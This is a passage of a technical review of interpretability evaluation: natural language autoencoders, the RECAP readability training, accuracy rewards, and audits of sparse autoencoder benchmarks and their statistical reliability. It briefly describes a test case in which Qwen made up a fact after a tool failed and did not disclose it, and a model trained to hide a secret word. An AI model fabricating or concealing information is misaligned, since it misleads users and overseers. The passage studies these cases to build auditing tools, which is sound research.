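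In one example, the false version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Single-claim changes like this increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. An explanation with one false claim but nearly the same wording therefore scored better than an accurate paraphrase.

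The 60.2% success rate may understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims, because the test assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true and checks only that the replacement is false. When the original claim was also false, neither version was correct. If half the original claims were false and the reconstructor picked at random in those cases, its success rate on the true ones would be about 70%. The experiment still shows that near-perfect identification is compatible with poor discrimination between similar claims.

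Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for distinguishing true explanations from similar false ones. The reconstructor's output may already contain some of the information this requires. A small classifier trained on that output separated original explanations from cosmetically altered ones with an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the usual similarity score. Nobody has yet tested the classifier on the harder versions, which contain one false claim.

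### Training the target model to be easier to read

An explanation can't accurately report details that the activation doesn't contain. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one claim at a time. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the normalised reconstruction score by more than 0.05. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that the activation supports, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. The NLA may also repeat a detail or imply it elsewhere, so changing one claim may leave the reconstructor with much of the same information.

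Simple classifiers trained on the activations also recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the details in the explanations may therefore be guesses that fit the subject. Rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affected the reconstruction taught it to raise the reward by combining and rearranging sentences, but its individual claims did not improve on a separate test.

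Dingeto instead trained the target model to keep chosen information easy to decode. The method, called RECAP, adds simple classifiers that read the activation during training and predict chosen facts, such as which words appeared in the recent text. The target model's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

where *w* sets how much the extra task matters. In the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen details almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The target model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001.

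The results were less complete on Pythia 160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. When Dingeto chose 64 words to keep decodable, 44% of the words that a new verbaliser reported as being in the text were actually there, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. Prediction loss rose by 0.010, which could be due to chance. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14–0.20.

A separate classifier applied to the activation was more reliable than the NLA's written explanation for checking whether a chosen word was present. It ranked the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary model. It still detected false claims when Dingeto edited explanations to maximise the reconstruction score.

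Like the earlier experiment with SoLU, RECAP puts the readability constraint in the target model. It helps only with information that researchers choose in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training without the extra classifiers. When Dingeto patched the activation that held the chosen information, the model's behaviour barely changed. RECAP can make it easier to check a claim about what an activation contains, but it cannot show that the model uses that information.

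### Rewarding accurate claims

A more direct fix is to reward the verbaliser for making true claims. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3 8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. A judge model compared each explanation with the original text and several possible continuations, rewarding specific, correct claims and penalising false ones.

Applying this reward throughout training made false claims less common, mainly by making the explanations vague. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward gave a more accurate but less informative description of an academic event, probably at a university.

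Applying the reward for only the last 50 of 550 training steps worked much better. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, while vagueness increased only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. Most other test scores did not get meaningfully worse, but the NLA's explanations became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations by steering.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser both activations from 28 layers and a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. Together with the accuracy reward, these changes improved most scores. But more context can also make it easier for a verbaliser to copy the text. In a separate version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, the longest copied stretch averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with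 no explanation, accounted for 64% of the variance. An NLA can therefore get a high reconstruction score partly by copying the most recent tokens.

To test usefulness more directly, they asked whether NLAs could reveal things that Qwen3 8B had trouble reporting, such as a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately when given the NLA's explanations than when given the document. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, did much better than Qwen did with either, so a stronger model could replace the NLA for these questions.

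Longer training did not always help. All the main test scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs became better at revealing a secret word that the target model had learned to hide, but worse at identifying a book's period and at mentioning methods that could have produced a mathematical answer. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that with more training, details that help reconstruction may displace details that are more useful to an auditor.

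Neither longer training nor the other changes made the NLAs better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, that is, whether the answer would have been different without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite similar results from Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong and others, who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

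The accuracy reward also excludes statements about the target model's inner state, because the judge can't confirm or refute them from the text. Training on checkable claims might make these statements more accurate too. Bazzani and Mossing built a test that could help check this, using cases where Qwen made up a fact after a tool failed and did not disclose it. The test measured whether the NLA's explanations described the fact as made up, but the results varied too much between training runs to compare different versions of the NLA.

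## How far the measures can be trusted

SAE scores also vary from one run to the next. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of the tests in SAEBench: automated readability, RAVEL, two versions of sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). A good test should give nearly the same score when repeated on the same SAE. Its scores should also improve as an SAE trains, separate better SAEs from worse ones, and agree with the true features in data where researchers know them.

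### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran each test five times on one public SAE, with about 65,000 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between the runs is noise in the test. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 *s*. To be 95% confident that two SAEs really differ, the gap has to be 2.78 times that:

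$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, average of Cause and Isolation | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
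| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Cause and Isolation each varied by almost 0.02 across runs, but their average varied by only 0.001, so runs with a higher Cause score must have had an Isolation score that was lower by nearly the same amount. The average is a stable way to rank SAEs, but someone planning an edit still needs both scores.

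Suppose SAE A scores 0.845 for readability and 0.65 for Cause, while SAE B scores 0.835 and 0.70. One run of each test doesn't show that A's latents are easier to read or worse for editing the model, so it doesn't show that one property came at the expense of the other. The gaps are 0.01 for readability and 0.05 for Cause, below the smallest reliable gaps of 0.016 and 0.075. Two equally good SAEs would differ by at least 0.01 in readability about 15% of the time, and by at least 0.05 in Cause about as often.

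Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the smallest reliable gaps to about 0.009 and 0.043, based on the multiplier of about 2.3 that Chanin's formula gives (the paper's text gives 1.6). If the gaps between A and B stayed the same, both would then barely count as real.

These thresholds also depend on the SAE. On a version with 16,000 latents, the Cause score had a standard deviation of only 0.008, which gives a threshold of 0.031. A Cause gap of 0.05 would be reliable there even from single runs, but a readability gap of 0.01 would not, because the readability threshold is about 0.012. Researchers should measure the noise on their own SAEs before deciding how many runs they need.

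### Telling SAEs apart during training

Repeating a test doesn't account for luck in training. Chanin therefore also scored SAEs at many points during training, starting with four very different ones: BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents. Readability, sparse probing and the average RAVEL score improved as training went on. TPP got worse in all four SAEs whenever the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR got worse in both BatchTopK SAEs, even at its standard setting of 10 latents. Someone relying on TPP or SCR could therefore conclude that training had damaged the SAE.

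A harder test compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested lengths the loss used at each step. Chanin trained each version with three random seeds and split the variance of every score into parts due to the version, the seed and the checkpoint within a run. A measure passed if the version accounted for more than 20% of the variance, which almost never happens with pure noise.

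Only seven of 34 measures passed. Four were basic statistics: squared error, variance explained, cosine similarity and the share of latents in use. The other three were the average RAVEL score and two settings of sparse probing on 113 datasets. Differences between versions accounted for 16% of the variance in readability but only 2% of the variance in RAVEL's Cause score. Each training seed had a different winner on Cause, although that would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random.

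The standard measures of functional faithfulness also failed the 20% rule, with KL divergence at 12% and prediction loss at 16%. The rule is somewhat harsh on them because it treats real improvement during training as variation between checkpoints. KL divergence still ranked the four versions in nearly the same order for every seed, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

The measures also agreed much less when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four close versions. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between versions of the same design therefore means little without several training runs, and many papers that propose a new constraint report only one run.

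### Agreement with known features

A score can be repeatable and improve with training but still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, researchers need data with known features. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger artificial data set than earlier ones, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each activation is again a sum of feature directions, with about 34 features present at a time. Some features are very common, others are very rare, and many are correlated. Two-thirds of all the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can appear only with its parent and never alongside a sibling. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, to imitate SAEs for real models, which probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

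When the true features are known, researchers can directly measure how well the latents recover them. One score pairs latents with features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The other, F1, measures how well a latent's activity matches the presence of its feature, and is 1 if they match perfectly. Both are necessary because, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes, a latent can have exactly the right direction but never activate when its feature is present.

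Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite reconstructing poorly. Even the best Matryoshka SAE had an F1 of only about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained on labelled examples of each feature. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, which suggests they were exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Stronger correlations between features also raised variance explained and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents were mixing features.

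Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a wider gap using 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Their SAEs had the right number of latents and the right L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The missing features were mostly rare, and a rare feature hardly affects the average error. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because when every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance and recovered only three features, while TopK recovered nearly all of them.

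Chanin then tested SAEBench's scores on 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data. The table shows the correlation between each score's ranking of the SAEs and a ranking by how closely their directions match the true features. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly.

| Score | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | 0.49 |
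| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations of features | 0.87 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

A perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR's correlation also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data, but most of these correlations come from only five trained SAEs each. Chanin therefore advises against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

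Chanin could not check the readability score or RAVEL in this way, because the artificial activations come with no text for a judge to read and no language model to edit. This is the audit's most serious gap for questions about readability and intervention, since the evidence that these two scores are stable does not show whether they reward the right latents.

As a crude check on the RAVEL and readability scores, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent activated on the same text as before but wrote another latent's direction. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, while readability stayed at 0.790. Every label was as accurate as before, but steering with any latent would have added an unrelated direction. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.694 for readability, so a score of about 0.7 is no evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

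### Scores from random networks and random directions

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should check interpretability methods in a similar way, by applying them to a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for. The simplest choice is a copy of the target model with random weights. If the trained model were no different from 19 such copies, it would have only a 5% chance of scoring higher than all of them.

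Heap and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a judge model predict which tokens activated each latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also distinguished trained networks from random ones in a one-layer model.

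In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and readability fell to about chance, so the judge was not simply approving everything. A network with random weights still responds consistently to the same token, so an SAE can learn a latent for "school", and a judge can describe it easily. The description would be correct, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

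Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, whereas in random networks they mostly still responded to one or a few. Reporting both readability and the number of different tokens that activate each latent would make it harder to mistake word detectors for learned concepts, although a latent that responds to many tokens isn't necessarily abstract.

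Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with its encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version could move each decoder direction, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. These are results for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of around 160:

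| SAE | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Similar or higher |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for readability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. That gap could be noise, because the scores come from a single run with 200 latents per SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

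The conclusion is reasonable, but the soft-frozen SAE is a weaker null case than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to an entirely different direction. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal. The fully frozen decoder is a better test of random directions. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on reconstruction and on RAVEL, where it had half or less of the trained SAE's advantage over an edit that does nothing. It matched the trained SAE on sparse probing, with a score of 0.70 at an L0 of 225, but with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often track a given concept by chance.

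An accurate label can also be too general to identify a latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that 82.1% of 722 human-labelled latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M shared their label with at least one other latent. Of the 722, 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is expected, because these 101 latents came from 18 layers and a model may represent plurals in many of them. But if several latents in one layer share a label, a reader can't tell from the label which one to ablate, or whether ablating one will be enough.

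### Error rates for latents and interventions

If a researcher chooses latents by testing thousands of them for association with a concept such as sentiment, many will appear related to it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

The method creates a fake copy of each latent's values. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but contain no extra information about the label. A classifier then predicts the label from the originals and copies together, and each latent gets a score:

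$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives to the latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight it gives to the copy. A latent unrelated to the label is equally likely to beat its copy or lose to it. The number of latents that lose by a wide margin is therefore an estimate of how many win by that margin through luck. The method selects latents with scores above the smallest threshold *t* for which

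$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 latents that scored above their copies by at least a certain margin, so at most 11 others can have scored below their copies by that much.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations, but the method limits only false positives, so it could have missed many latents that carry information about sentiment. The limit is also approximate because the method assumes the latents' values are normally distributed, whereas SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero.

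A bigger problem for interventions is that the labels are people's judgements of the reviews, not the model's outputs, so a latent can be a true discovery even if the model never uses it. Guo and colleagues make the same point about error control in general. Their selection method also limited false discoveries, but removing the latent it ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish".

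A newer approach puts error limits on the interventions themselves. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the result as an average score over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives the number of trials needed to estimate that average to within ε, with an error probability of δ:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

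It would take 738 trials to estimate how often an ablation has its predicted effect, with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true rate. Testing 500 latents and reporting the best one requires a smaller allowed chance of error (δ) for each, which raises the figure to 1,981 trials per latent.

This bound is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance. In practice, people look at early results and stop when they seem convincing, so Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. A version that adapts to the variation in the scores needs far fewer trials. For a proposed circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, the adaptive version needed 102 trials to establish that restoring the circuit recovered at least 90% of the original behaviour on average, while a more basic version needed 1,875.

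The result still depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. On a small image classifier, Asiaee compared the original network with a simplified one that kept half the units in a layer. The two agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. For the same reason, a claim that a latent controls a behaviour should state the range of steering strengths it covers. Asiaee did not test SAEs, and a certified score can still measure the wrong thing, but the method would suit ablation and steering experiments, whose outcomes researchers can usually score between 0 and 1.

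### Which measures reveal which failures

The table matches the main ways in which an interpretability model can mislead with the measures that would reveal or miss them.

| Failure | Measures that can reveal it | Measures that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage: active latents have values that are too small | Length of the reconstruction compared with the original; variance explained | Readability; cosine similarity |
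| Absorption: a narrow latent takes over part of a broad one's job | Tests of a latent on every case its label covers; ablating each active latent in turn | Variance explained; loss recovered; readability with random controls |
| Mixed features: one latent combines several | Comparison with known features; RAVEL's Isolation score; readability at weak activations | Variance explained, which mixing can raise; readability at the strongest activations |
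| Reconstruction of directions that behaviour ignores | Ablation of those latents; KL divergence, if the reconstruction leaves out directions that matter | Variance explained; readability |
| Latents that detect a concept but do not produce it | Ablation; gradients; steering score | Readability; sparse probing; knockoff selection |
| Side effects of an edit | RAVEL's Isolation score; tests of unrelated abilities | Ablation effect on a single output; readability |
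| False text from a natural language autoencoder | Checking claims against the source text; interventions, for claims about the model's internal state | Variance explained; paraphrase tests |

The last row is the clearest example of explanations scoring well without being true. An NLA that started from deliberately implausible explanations reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

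Ablation appears in several rows, so an ablation that has no effect needs further tests. Suppose the model can still name the first letter of a word after a latent labelled "starts with S" is removed. The first check is whether the latent was active on that word. If it wasn't, another latent may have absorbed the feature, and ablating the other active latents one at a time may find it. If it was, directional ablation can remove whatever shrinkage left behind. If that has no effect, removing the latent together with similar ones tests whether they were compensating for its loss. It is reasonable to suspect that the latent detects the letter without helping the model to name it only if none of these ablations has an effect.

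An ablation that changes the answer also needs checking, because any large enough edit can disrupt a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing it with other edits of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring outputs that should stay the same. If removing the "starts with S" latent makes the model worse at naming first letters, but an equally large change in a random direction does too, the experiment shows only that the model is sensitive to damage at that layer.
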